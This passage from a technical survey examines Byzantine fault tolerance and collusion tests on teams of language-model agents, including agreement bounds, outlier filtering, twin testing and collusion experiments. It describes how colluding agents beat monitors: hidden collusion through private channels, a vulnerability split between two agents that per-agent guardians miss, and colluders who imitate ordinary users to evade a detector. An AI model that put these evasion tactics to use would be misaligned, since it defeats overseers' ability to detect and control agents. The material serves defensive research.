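| Sealed majority vote | Colluders cannot influence honest votes | Fewer than half the lead: 2 of 7 at six to one | One answer per agent | No discussion; close votes may need a person |
| Message ensemble (Sun and colleagues) | Honest messages are sound, and enough subsets agree | 2 of 9 senders with subsets of two | 36 runs in that case | The agent combines only two messages at a time |
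| Memory ablation (*SMSR*) | Few retrieved entries are poisoned | Limits entries, not agents | Several runs, such as five | Each run may miss useful entries |
| Policy smoothing (Mu and colleagues) | All agents follow their policies, and input errors are small | No compromised agents | 10,000 noisy samples | Noise can lower the reward |
| Smoothing for language models (Hu and colleagues) | False information stays close to the truth | No specific number | Grows in proportion to the samples | Noise may blur decisions; not measured without an attack |
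| SecMAS (Wang and colleagues) | Honest answers are close to the correct one | At most 4 of 10 in each group | One embedding per answer and 45 comparisons for ten agents | Comparable to other aggregation rules |

Every number in the third column refers to the moment of the decision. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that standard fault-tolerance models assume a fixed, known number of bad agents, while a malicious instruction can spread from one language-model agent to another. Suppose such an instruction reaches one of the seven reviewers on Monday, and each compromised reviewer infects one more every day. Two are compromised on Tuesday and four on Wednesday. By then a certificate against two colluders no longer holds, even if the winning option still leads by five votes.

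## Guarantees from agreement protocols, and whether language-model agents keep them

A sealed vote depends on trusted software to collect and count the answers. If the seven payment reviewers belong to different companies, they may have no counter that they all trust, and then they have to settle the result by messaging one another. This makes equivocation possible: a colluder can tell three reviewers that it approves a payment and the other three that it rejects it. The two groups then count different votes, so the honest reviewers may reach opposite results.

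Byzantine agreement is the task of preventing this. All honest agents must end with the same decision, and if they all start with the same view, that view must be the decision. Around 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that *n* agents can guarantee this against *f* Byzantine agents only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

The theorem assumes that every pair of agents has a reliable direct channel, that all agents work in step, and that they cannot sign their messages. Under these assumptions, a group of seven agents can tolerate two Byzantine members, and a group needs ten agents to tolerate three.

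### Why three agents cannot expose one liar

Suppose agent A must tell agents B and C whether to make a payment, and one of the three may be lying. B hears "pay" from A, but C reports that A said "reject". B cannot tell whether A told them different things or C is lying. Because C may be the liar, B has to follow A and pay. But if A is the liar and told C "reject", C has to reject by the same reasoning, and the two honest agents disagree. The same argument applies to 3*f* agents, because they can be split into three groups of *f* that take the roles of A, B and C.

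Adding a fourth agent, D, solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what A said, and each takes the majority of the three reports. If A is the liar, the other three are honest and compare the same reports, so they reach the same result. If C is the liar, B and D each still have two true reports. Digital signatures would also help, because C could not then forge a message from A.

Protection against more liars takes more rounds of messages. With two liars among seven agents, the protocol that Lamport, Shostak and Pease published in 1982 takes three rounds and uses 156 messages to spread one agent's vote, or 1,092 to spread all seven. Anand and Pappas (2026) recount in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that no protocol can guarantee exact agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds when up to f agents may lie.

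If some agents have no direct channel to one another, *f* must also be less than half the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two. A ring has a connectivity of 2, so agents in a ring, like the ten that Hu and colleagues tested, cannot guarantee exact agreement against even one Byzantine agent.

Agreement also does not guarantee a correct decision. If every honest reviewer mistakenly approves a fraudulent invoice, the protocol requires them all to pay it. If the honest reviewers are split, the colluders may determine whether it is paid.

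### Replacing a trusted mediator with messages

For decisions that need more than a shared yes or no, agents can use a mediator, a trusted party that privately collects what each agent knows and tells each one what to do. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) shows when agents can get the same result by exchanging messages among themselves, while staying (k,t)-robust against *k* gain-seeking colluders and *t* Byzantine agents. The last row of the table comes from *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021). The last two columns apply the conditions to seven agents.

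| What the agents can rely on | Condition | Colluders tolerated if *t* = 0 | Colluders tolerated if *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels | n > 3k + 3t | 2 | 1 |
| Known payoffs and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 1 |
| Broadcast, with a small error | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 2 |
| Cryptography, with a small error | n > k + 3t | 6 | 3 |
| Cryptography and a public-key register, with a small error | n > k + t | 6 | 5 |
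| Private channels with unlimited delays | n > 4k + 4t | 1 | 0 |

A punishment is a strategy the remaining agents can use to leave everyone worse off than if nobody had deviated. Broadcast guarantees that all agents receive the same message, which rules out equivocation. A small error means that a deviating agent may gain up to a small limit chosen in advance.

The second row is of doubtful use for language-model agents, because it requires known payoffs and agents that are deterred by the prospect of losing them. The last row may be the most realistic, since these agents' response times can vary widely. The other agents cannot tell an honest agent whose messages are late from a Byzantine agent that stays silent, so they have to be able to finish without it. A designer can enforce deadlines and use the first row instead, but any honest agent that misses a deadline then counts towards *t*.

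These theorems guarantee only the robustness that the system already has with a mediator. Four colluding reviewers can outvote the other three whether or not a mediator counts the votes, so the sixes in the table do not imply protection against them. When one of the theorems' conditions fails, messages cannot reproduce every mediated arrangement, but they may still reproduce a particular one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that removing the mediator shifts trust to the private channels and, in some cases, to the register of keys. A company that runs all seven reviewers will usually find it easier to run the vote counter too than to replace it with a protocol.

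### Filtering extreme values

Agents that have to agree on a number, such as a fraud score, can use a simpler method. In each round, an agent discards the F highest and F lowest values it has received, then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones. Suppose F is 2, four honest neighbours report 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and two colluders report 1.0. The agent discards both colluders' values, the 0.2 and one 0.3, which leaves 0.3 and 0.4. If at most F neighbours lie, any false value that remains is between two honest values.

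Whether the agents converge depends on which agents can hear from which others, and high connectivity does not guarantee it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives an example with two groups of agents. Suppose each group has ten agents, all linked to one another, and each agent also has one link to a partner in the other group. The connectivity is 10, so agents running a protocol that uses the whole network's layout could tolerate four Byzantine agents. But if one group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and F is 1, every agent discards its partner's value as an outlier, and the groups never agree even though no agent is Byzantine.

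A property called r-robustness rules this out. A network is r-robust if, for every two non-empty groups of agents with no member in common, at least one group contains an agent with at least *r* neighbours outside its own group. The two offices are only 1-robust. If the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours, the filter guarantees that the honest agents converge. A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust, so this condition covers only F = 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and such a network can tolerate two Byzantine agents.

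Checking the property by brute force means going through every pair of groups. There are 966 pairs with seven agents, 1.7 billion with 20 and about 3 × 10⁴⁷ with 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for every *r* of 2 or more. As with the split approval rights, failure is easier to prove than success, because a tester only has to name two groups that break the rule. For *r* = 2, the task is closely related to the matching cut problem, which is known to be hard. A matching cut splits a network in two so that no agent has more than one link across the split, as the boundary between the two offices does.

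Exact methods can still handle some networks. *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) turns the search over pairs of groups into an integer program, and *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) extends this to a finer measure that also counts the agents with enough outside neighbours. If any agent has fewer than *r* neighbours, the network isn't r-robust, and no solver is needed to check this.

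Zhang and colleagues show that r-robustness appears in large random networks at about the same density of links as ordinary connectivity, so random networks are mostly safe. But companies don't connect their agents at random, and two departments whose agents talk mostly within their own department are close to the bad example.

### Self-anchored consensus

Written answers have no highest and lowest values to discard. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, replace the sorting with a judgement by the agent that receives the answers. Their method, self-anchored consensus, repeats four steps:

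1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores every answer it receives, and its own, from 0 to 1 for correctness.
3. Among the answers that scored below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It rewrites its answer using the ones that remain.

With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 calls to a language model, compared with seven for a sealed vote.

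Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. Every agent then has at least F + 1 neighbours, so at least one answer survives the filter. Robustness also prevents the filter from splitting the network into groups that no longer receive answers from one another. If at most F of a reliable agent's neighbours are Byzantine, every answer that agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent.

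This guarantee is weaker than the one the (2F + 1) condition gives for numbers. It doesn't ensure that the agents agree or are right, and each agent's scores are only its own opinion. A false answer that looks convincing passes the filter, and an overconfident agent that is wrong may discard its neighbours' correct answers. Because the guarantee is weaker, a fully connected group of seven meets its condition with F = 3, one more than Byzantine agreement allows.

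In tests with one attacker, discussion under this method mostly helped the weaker models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of honest agents in a fully connected group rose from 42% to 55% for the weak agents and from 68% to 72% for the strong ones. A harder test had four honest agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers. The honest agents solved every problem before the discussion and 93% after it. A sealed vote before the discussion would have scored 100%, because the four correct answers would have outnumbered the three wrong ones.

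### Four experiments with language models

Other experiments seem to give conflicting results on how well language-model agents resist Byzantine members. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report groups of seven agents that tolerate six malicious ones. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that agents often fail to agree even when none is malicious. Anand and Pappas found failures well inside the range where agreement is possible in theory.

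| Experiment | Models | Task and network | Attackers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-4o-mini; GPT-3.5-turbo as attackers | Ten maths and ten safety questions; seven agents in several network shapes | Six weaker models with ordinary helpful instructions | Group correct on 70–90% of maths and 10–90% of safety questions |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B | Agree on an honest agent's starting number, from 0 to 50; fully connected | One to four, told to prevent agreement while seeming cooperative | 41.6% success without attackers; lower with them |
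| Anand and Pappas | Llama-3.2-3B | Agree on any whole number from 0 to 50; 15 honest agents, fully or partly connected | Told to pull the others towards high or low values | With two attackers and full connection, 10% success without a filter and 100% with one |
| Lee and colleagues, one of several tests | Qwen3-4B, with and without extended reasoning | AIME 2025 maths problems; seven agents in three network designs | One, repeating a weak model's answers and claiming full confidence | With full connection, honest majority correct on 77% of problems |

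In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, the larger model succeeded in 67.4% of the runs without attackers and the smaller one in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present reduced the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were. When real attackers joined eight honest agents, most failures were timeouts, and the group rarely settled on a wrong value.

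Fifteen honest agents could in theory withstand seven attackers. In Anand and Pappas's tests, fifteen honest agents never agreed against six, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Any shared number counted as success, so agents that always proposed 25 would have succeeded every time, regardless of the number of attackers.

These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists, not that agents will find one when a prompt asks them to agree. When Anand and Pappas had software remove the extreme values before the agents saw them, the fully connected groups agreed in nearly every run, even when the filter was set for six attackers and there were fewer or none. A designer can go further and have ordinary code run the whole agreement protocol, so that each language model supplies only its initial view.

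The filter also kept working with more attackers than the theory allows, but this is weak evidence of its strength. The attackers were told to push towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and they did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas point out that attackers who stayed within the range of honest values could evade it. The samples are also small. With two attackers and no filter, success rates over ten runs ranged from 10% to 70% across similar settings.

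### Six malicious agents out of seven

The attackers in the study by Zheng and colleagues were copies of an older model with the same helpful instructions as the honest agent. Nobody optimised them or told them to attack, and the paper's "attack strategies" are choices of where in the network to place them. The result therefore does not violate the classical bound, which allows only two attackers, although it appears to.

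The older model was also often right. In the maths experiment, 63% to 71% of the agents' answers were correct before any discussion, or 4.4 to 5 of the seven agents. Only one agent was honest, so on average at least 3.4 of the six "malicious" ones were correct. Zheng and colleagues compare this group with traditional agents, which gave fixed answers and tolerated only two or three malicious members. With two malicious members, five of the seven traditional agents were right, so the two groups started with about the same number of correct answers.

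The safety questions are better evidence that language models can recognise a good answer. At most 2.4 agents on average were right at first, yet the fully connected group eventually answered 80% of the questions correctly. But all ten questions were harmless and the mistake was refusing to help, so a group that always answered helpfully would have scored 100%.

Zheng and colleagues then weighted each answer by a measure of confidence. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In the stronger version of this method, a small classifier estimates from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. With this version, the group got all ten questions right in both tasks, although only one agent in seven was right at the start. Ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible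 with a true success rate of about 74%.

Zheng and colleagues measure something different from Byzantine agreement. They count correct answers against one behaviour of the Byzantine agents, whereas the classical bound applies to protocols that must succeed against every possible behaviour. The bound also concerns agents that cannot recognise a correct answer when they see one. If agents can, a single honest agent may be enough. When exactly six of seven agents are Byzantine, there is only one honest agent, so the requirement that all honest agents agree is trivially met.

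Lee and colleagues found that a single attacker that always claimed a confidence of 1.0 reduced the accuracy of a fully connected group using the confidence-weighted method from 62% to zero on AIME 2025. They were promoting a rival method, but the failure follows from the rule, since every agent hears the attacker and adopts the most confident answer. The six-of-seven result is therefore evidence that a group can cope with weak members, and the limit of two still applies to a company that needs guaranteed agreement among seven agents without signatures.

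### Running duplicate nodes under one identity

None of the four experiments tested equivocation, the behaviour that makes the classical bound so strict. Berdoz and colleagues did not allow it, the attackers in Anand and Pappas's experiment broadcast one value to all their neighbours, and the attackers in the other two experiments gave poor answers. Engineers who build Byzantine-tolerant databases and payment systems do test for it, and *Twins* (Bano, Sonnino and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do so with little effort.

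Their method lets testers produce Byzantine behaviour without writing any malicious code. It runs two copies of a node, called twins, with the same identity, the same signing keys and the correct, unmodified software. To the rest of the system, the twins appear to be one node that contradicts itself. If they receive different inputs, they send conflicting proposals. If one twin votes, the other has no record of that vote and may vote for something else.

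A system of seven nodes, A to G, is built to survive two faults, and five votes make a decision final. The tester gives F and G twins, F′ and G′, and controls which messages arrive. One group is A, B, E, F and G, and the other is C, D, E, F′ and G′. Each group has five members, so each could finalise a different decision. Only E is both honest and in both groups. Correct software makes E vote only once, which leaves one group a vote short. If a bug erases E's record of its first vote, both decisions become final and the test exposes the bug.

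A scenario generator varies the number of nodes, the groups that can communicate in each round and that round's leader. A scenario executor runs each scenario and controls message delivery. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Nine running copies can form two groups in 255 ways, which gives 17 million sequences over three rounds and 4.2 billion over four, before counting the choice of leader. Bano and colleagues could run 44 million scenarios a day on DiemBFT, the core of a payment system developed at Facebook, so four rounds would take about three months. They shorten the search by dropping scenarios that match another except for the names of the nodes or, in some settings, by letting only faulty nodes lead.

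Bano and colleagues found no errors in DiemBFT. To check the test, they inserted three subtle bugs, and the test exposed them within minutes. They also gave twins to one node more than the system is designed to tolerate, and conflicting decisions appeared within seconds, as the theory predicts. Using four nodes and 11 rounds, the method revealed a new flaw in another protocol, Fast-HotStuff. They also showed by hand that a short scenario of this kind reproduces a flaw in the Zyzzyva protocol that had gone unnoticed for 11 years.

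The payment company could test its reviewers the same way by running two instances of one reviewer under the same account, showing them different versions of an invoice and letting each talk to different colleagues. The test would show whether the surrounding software detects that one account has both approved and rejected the same payment. Such conflicts can arise without an attacker, since a company may run several instances of an agent under one account with no shared memory.

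Other parts of the method transfer less well. A database node follows fixed rules, so one run of a scenario is often enough, but a language model may respond differently each time, so the tester has to repeat every scenario. Bano and colleagues have no theory of which attacks twins cover, and they argue from experience that only a few ways of breaking a protocol's rules matter. Language-model agents have many more options because they also exchange arguments. A twin behaves like an honest agent with different information, so it will never invent an invoice, flatter a colleague or agree on a code word with another colluder.

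## Collusion tests on language-model agents

Agents that agree on a plan can do things that a twin never would. Several research groups have tested this by setting up teams of language-model agents in which a few members share a separate goal, and often a private channel, and measuring the effect on the team's work. *Colosseum* is the most useful of these studies for worst-case testing because its tasks have a numerical objective, so a tester can calculate both how much a coalition harms the team's performance and how well the coalition's members do.

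### A team task with a hidden objective

In a distributed constraint optimisation problem, each agent controls some of the decisions, and the system objective is a sum of local rewards:

F(x) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ),

where x is the list of all decisions and xⱼ is the part of it that affects the j-th reward.

In the main experiment in *Colosseum*, six agents divide software tickets among themselves, and each claims one ticket or none. The team earns points for every ticket claimed, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for effort and for duplicate claims. Effort depends on how well an agent's skills match the ticket. Each agent can see only its own effort levels, so they exchange messages for several rounds before they choose. In two other tasks, agents schedule meetings and move patients through hospitals.

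Because the agents choose only once, a tester can replace the coalition's choices in the formula and recalculate the score without running the agents again. But these tests can't detect coalitions that build trust or prepare an attack over a long period.

A colluding agent also has a hidden objective, F_c. *Colosseum* models such an agent as one that tries to maximise

(1 − λ) F(x) + λ F_c(x).

An agent with λ = 0 is loyal to the team, and one with λ = 1 pursues only the hidden objective. Language models don't compute this formula, so the tester uses λ to describe how strongly a prompt pushes an agent towards the hidden objective, then judges from the agent's behaviour how far it pursued that objective. In unprompted collusion, the prompt corresponds to λ = 0 but the behaviour suggests a higher value.

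### Regret and coalition advantage

The overall regret is the team's shortfall from a reference outcome:

F(reference) − F(observed).

The reference is the best possible outcome if the tester can compute it, or otherwise what the same team achieves without collusion. This measures the damage to the team but doesn't show who benefits. For that, the tester needs each agent's own regret, δᵢ, which is the highest reward that agent i could have obtained by changing only its own decision, minus the reward it actually got. Then

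coalition advantage = average δᵢ outside the coalition − average δᵢ inside it.

Suppose A and B collude in a team of four.

| Agent | Reward | Best reward it could have had by changing its own choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (coalition) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| B (coalition) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The average regret is 0.5 inside the coalition and 2 outside it, so the coalition advantage is 1.5. A and B did nearly as well as they could have, while C and D passed up better options, perhaps because A and B persuaded them to.

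The coalition advantage can be zero even when collusion succeeds. Suppose the colluders claim the two best tickets, worth 10 each, and the other agents take the best of what remains, worth 4 each. If the penalty for a duplicate claim is high enough, no agent could do better by changing only its own choice, so every agent's regret is zero. The coalition advantage is then also zero, although the colluders earn two and a half times as much as the others.

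Neither measure gives the worst case, D(k), because each describes a single observed attack. *Colosseum* also gives an upper bound, but only the obvious one that damage cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

### Giving two agents a private channel

The central experiment tests whether ordinary agents start to collude when they have the opportunity. The researchers pick two agents at random and give them a channel that the others can't read. The prompts are the same as in a control run where all agents share one public channel, and they don't suggest using the private channel against the team. In a second version, the prompt tells the two agents to maximise their combined reward. The researchers supply the channel in this experiment, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident set up their own message board.

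A language model, GPT-5.4, then reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5, averaged over three differently worded questions. Combining this score with the coalition advantage gives four possible outcomes.

| | Coalition gains an advantage | Coalition gains no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages show collusion | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | No sign of collusion |

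A monitor that reads only the agents' messages misses hidden collusion. One that checks only results misses failed attempts to collude, and similar attempts may succeed once the agents become more capable.

Three people rated 36 of the transcripts to check the judge. The judge's ranking agreed fairly well with theirs on the simplest question (rank correlation 0.67), but less well on the other two, which ask about attempts to influence other agents (0.37 and 0.42).

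### Nineteen models with and without instructions to collude

The next table counts the models in which each measure rose compared with the control runs.

| Change from the control runs | No instruction to collude | Instructed to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

If the private channel had no effect and each model's coalition advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more of the 19 models about 32% of the time, so the first result is close to what chance would produce. It would rise in 15 or more about 1% of the time, so instructions to collude probably do help the coalition.

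Uninstructed agents with a private channel changed what they wrote, but there is no reliable evidence that they gained from it. An appendix to *Colosseum* compares the average changes over ten matched runs per model. The judge's score rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71), while the coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.25). The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion as mainly attempted collusion. The main text instead reads the left-hand column as hidden collusion, because many models gained an advantage and few wrote anything suspicious. But the two rows use different thresholds, since any rise in advantage counts while the judge's score has to rise by a full point.

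Even "attempted collusion" may be too strong a description. In one published example, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking, suggests one for the partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, which is what the team's designer would want. One of the judge's questions also lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so a private channel might raise the score even if its content is harmless. The channel also gives the pair both privacy and more opportunity to communicate, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A control run in which the pair has an extra channel that everybody can read would help separate them.

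The strongest evidence that uninstructed agents gain from a private channel comes from GPT-4.1-mini. Over 50 matched runs, the channel increased its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first ten runs, so the estimate is probably too high if the 50 include those ten. A new set of runs would settle the question for this model, but not for the other 18.

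Instructions also don't guarantee competent collusion. Two Kimi-K2 agents planned together in their messages but often failed to choose the tickets that would have benefited them. To test whether other agents were taking those tickets first, the researchers let the colluders choose first. This made no significant difference, because the colluders had been passing over better tickets that were still available.

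The simplest prompt, which told these agents to maximise the coalition's combined reward, also gave them a larger advantage than prompts that urged deception and manipulation. Testers therefore can't assume that a more aggressive prompt makes a stronger attack.

To counter private agreements, the researchers had a second language model read the private channel and report to the whole team any explicit agreement about tickets. In 40 pairs of runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents that were told to collude, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The reduction is statistically significant, but the interval for its size is wide, from 0.7 to 6.1. Colluders who disguised their agreement as ordinary conversation might escape the audit. Because the auditor must flag every private agreement about who does what, it would also report honest agents who were only avoiding duplicate work.

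### The hospital's resource provisioner

In the hospital task, department agents schedule patients for services such as surgery and radiology, and one agent, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies between hospitals. The researchers compared coalitions that included the provisioner with coalitions of departments from a single hospital. They gave the coalitions three different goals. The table shows overall regret on a scale where 0 is best.

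| Coalition's goal | With the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Gain without visibly harming the team | 0.04–0.09 | Close to normal |
| Gain regardless of the harm | 0.04–0.09 | 0.07–0.19 |
| Harm the team, even at the coalition's own expense | 0.16–0.30 | 0.13–0.20 for GPT models, 0.07 for Kimi-K2 |

Coalitions that included the provisioner were better than department coalitions at both benefiting themselves and causing harm. When they pursued their own gain, their members' average regret was only 0.02 to 0.08, and the team performed about as well as it did without collusion. A monitor that tracked only the hospitals' performance would have missed the collusion. Department coalitions that tried to gain without being detected had regrets of 0.20 to 0.32, because they controlled too little.

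The third goal comes closest to measuring D(k), because the attackers accept losses. A tester who tried only department coalitions would have estimated the worst regret at about 0.20 instead of 0.30. Grouping the agents by role would have avoided this mistake, because the provisioner has a role of its own. *Colosseum* recommends tighter access controls or independent checks for agents like the provisioner but doesn't test either.

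### Influencing the other agents

A coalition can do more damage if it also changes what outsiders do. *Colosseum* tested three forms of persuasion on the ticket task: advice that only seemed helpful, claims of authority, and offers to trade favours. It concludes that persuasion generally lowers the coalition's regret, because at least one tactic did so in eight of nine combinations of model and network.

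But this is weak evidence. If persuasion had no effect, at least one of three tactics would still beat the control three quarters of the time, or in nearly seven of the nine combinations. Individual tactics lowered the coalition's average regret in only 13 of 27 comparisons, about what chance would give, and each average comes from five runs. In the worst cases, claims of authority and offers of favours raised the coalition's regret to more than 2.6 times the control value, because the colluders all went after the same ticket.

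In the meeting task, adversarial agents spread false claims that a colleague was unavailable. When they all made the same claim about one colleague, belief in it rose roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries. When each adversary targeted a different colleague, fewer agents believed the claims, but the resulting schedule was worse. A tester who measured only how far the misinformation spread would therefore have chosen the less damaging attack.

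Giving every agent a reliable record of the targeted colleague's availability reduced acceptance of the false claim from 8 of 40 cases to none. This works for facts the company can record, such as calendars and account numbers, but does not help with matters of judgement, such as whether an invoice looks suspicious.

### A vulnerability split between two agents

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for running the same attacks and defences on different multi-agent systems. In its most informative experiment, coding agents fix separate faults in a shared software project. In one version, a single compromised agent also tries to secretly insert a security vulnerability. In the other, two agents each write a part that looks harmless, and the parts create a vulnerability only when combined.

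The agents ran on GPT-5.4. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 50 runs with each defence.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Security warning in the agents' prompts | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor that sees one action at a time | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian that sees one agent's whole history | 12% | 34% |
| Second model that summarises everything an agent reads | 48% | 24% |

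The monitor and the guardian stopped most attacks by a single agent but had no measurable effect on the pair. Even the guardian, which keeps a full record of each agent's actions, evaluates each record separately, so it never checks the two halves of the vulnerability together. None of the four defences inspects the combined code, so a reviewer that does would be the obvious next defence to test.

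The drop from 30% to 24% in the last row could be due to chance. That defence also clearly lowered the share of faults that the agents fixed when there was no attack, by 9.2 percentage points. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of attack-free tasks, but it had no detectable effect on normal work because the agents tried again. Raising its threshold for blocking made such mistakes rarer but increased the single attacker's success rate from 12% to 30%.

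Two colluders are at least as dangerous as one attacker, because one can always attack alone while the other works normally. Without a defence, the best attack by a pair must therefore succeed at least 72% of the time, assuming that any inserted vulnerability counts as success. The 30% in the first row measures only one of the pair's possible tactics. That tactic beats the lone attack only when the monitor or the guardian is running, so a tester has to repeat the search after adding a defence.

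Hagag and colleagues also ran the ticket task from *Colosseum* and found no measurable benefit from collusion. Across several models, coalition members often earned less than the honest agents. This doesn't necessarily contradict the increases in 15 of 19 models, because the experiments differ. Hagag and colleagues define coalition advantage as the difference in average reward, not in regret, so it also depends on which agents happened to suit the available tickets. In their tests of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, coalitions also included three quarters of the agents, which left few outsiders to exploit. The two studies suggest that any gains from collusion on this task are small and depend on the details of the test.

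### Colluders who rarely refuse and rarely succeed

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They wrote 50 cases for each type of attack and ran them with ten language models. In the collusion cases, some agents had altered prompts with instructions to work together towards a harmful action. In another set, a single agent disrupted the team with false or nonsensical output. The table gives success rates for three ways of organising the team, with averages calculated from the published results.

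| How the team takes turns | Collusion, average | Collusion, range across models | One disruptive agent, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central agent assigns the work | 4% | 2–12% | 44% |
| Agents act in a fixed order | 13% | 6–34% | 47% |
| Each agent chooses the next | 3% | 0–8% | 47% |

These collusion rates are low mainly because the agents failed at the harmful task. They refused in at most 6% of cases, and in nearly all the others they tried but failed. In some, only one colluder completed its part, which Kavathekar and colleagues do not count as a success. Failure is less reassuring than refusal, because a more capable model might complete the same task. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date.

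The attack instructions were also weak. In the earlier comparison with MASTRIKE, *TAMAS*-style attacks succeeded far less often than those from a Shapley-guided search that revised its instructions. Much of the apparent safety in the table could therefore be due to weak testing rather than the teams' robustness.

### A hundred colluders who adapt

Of these studies, *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* gives its attackers the most freedom. It simulates a social network and an online marketplace with 1,000 agents, 100 of them malicious. The malicious agents spread misinformation on the social network and promote fraudulent sellers in the marketplace. After acting, they review the results, revise their strategies and share what they have learned. Each agent is active in 2% of time steps, so about two malicious agents act in each step.

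The researchers varied the number of colluding agents while keeping their total activity constant. A single malicious agent reduced the spread of misinformation, while more than ten increased it considerably. The increase levelled off as the number of colluders approached 100. A tester who tried only one malicious agent would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about a group. The researchers suspect that one agent's narrow activity led the recommendation system to promote only a small part of the misleading content.

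Coalitions without a leader did more harm than coalitions in which one agent assigned the tasks, apparently because their members tried a wider range of behaviour. In theory, a central controller with all the members' information can do at least as well as a leaderless coalition, so the result reflects the limitations of the small language model (Qwen2.5-7B) that acted as leader. An attack search that uses a single model to plan for the whole coalition may therefore miss attacks that separate agents would discover.

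The researchers tried three countermeasures:

- Warning labels on all malicious posts, starting halfway through the simulation, slowed the spread of misinformation and stopped the growth of fraudulent sellers' profits. The colluders responded by writing many more new posts in more careful language. The labels were idealised, because the simulation identified every malicious post correctly.
- Accurate information that the benign agents received in advance also helped, but less than the labels did.
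- Bans on agents that a GPT-4 detector judged malicious worked better than advance information and less well than the labels. After seeing others banned, the remaining colluders imitated ordinary users, and the detector caught a smaller share of them.

The detector's average accuracy fell from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. The share of colluders it catches is more informative than its accuracy, because nine in ten agents were benign at the start and a detector that never flagged anyone would have been 90% accurate.

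### From chosen cases to a search for the worst one

As worst-case tests, these experiments differ mainly in how the testers chose the coalition and how much freedom they gave it.

| Experiment | Agents | Coalition | Do the attackers adapt? | Measure of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colosseum*, tickets | 6 | 2, drawn at random | They plan during a run but don't learn from earlier runs | Regret and coalition advantage |
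| *Colosseum*, hospital | Departments and one provisioner | Two kinds, chosen by role | The researchers revised the instructions by hand | Regret |
| Hagag and colleagues, shared code | Several | 2, set by the tester | No, the attacks follow fixed templates | Share of successful attacks |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | 4 | Set by the tester | No, the prompts are fixed | Share of successful attacks |
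| *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* | 1,000 | Up to 100, set by the tester | Yes, including to countermeasures | Engagement with false posts, fraudulent sales |

None of these tests searches systematically for the most dangerous coalition, and most also fix the colluders' tactics or give them only one short attempt. Each result is therefore a lower bound, often a loose one, on what a coalition of that size could do. Hagag and colleagues point out that their fixed attacks probably make the defences look better than they are. Averages over runs or over randomly drawn pairs are even looser bounds, because one dangerous pair may barely change the average when most pairs are harmless.

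A thorough search of possible coalitions is affordable for small teams. Hagag and colleagues report a cost of about $41 for 50 runs of a coding task with four faults. At that price per coalition, testing all six pairs in a team of four would cost about $245. Even if runs with 20 agents cost no more than runs with four, testing all 190 pairs in a team of 20 would cost about $7,700, and testing all 15,504 five-member coalitions would cost about $630,000. Letting the attackers revise their tactics after each failure would multiply these costs.

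The ticket task is a starting point that needs far less computation, because the tester can calculate the score for any combination of choices. If there are ten tickets, each of the six agents has 11 options, including claiming nothing, so a pair has 121 joint choices. A tester could record what the agents choose without collusion and then recalculate the score for every joint choice of all 15 pairs. That takes only 1,815 calculations and no further calls to a language model. The results would show the greatest damage that any pair could do by changing its own claims while the other four agents keep theirs.

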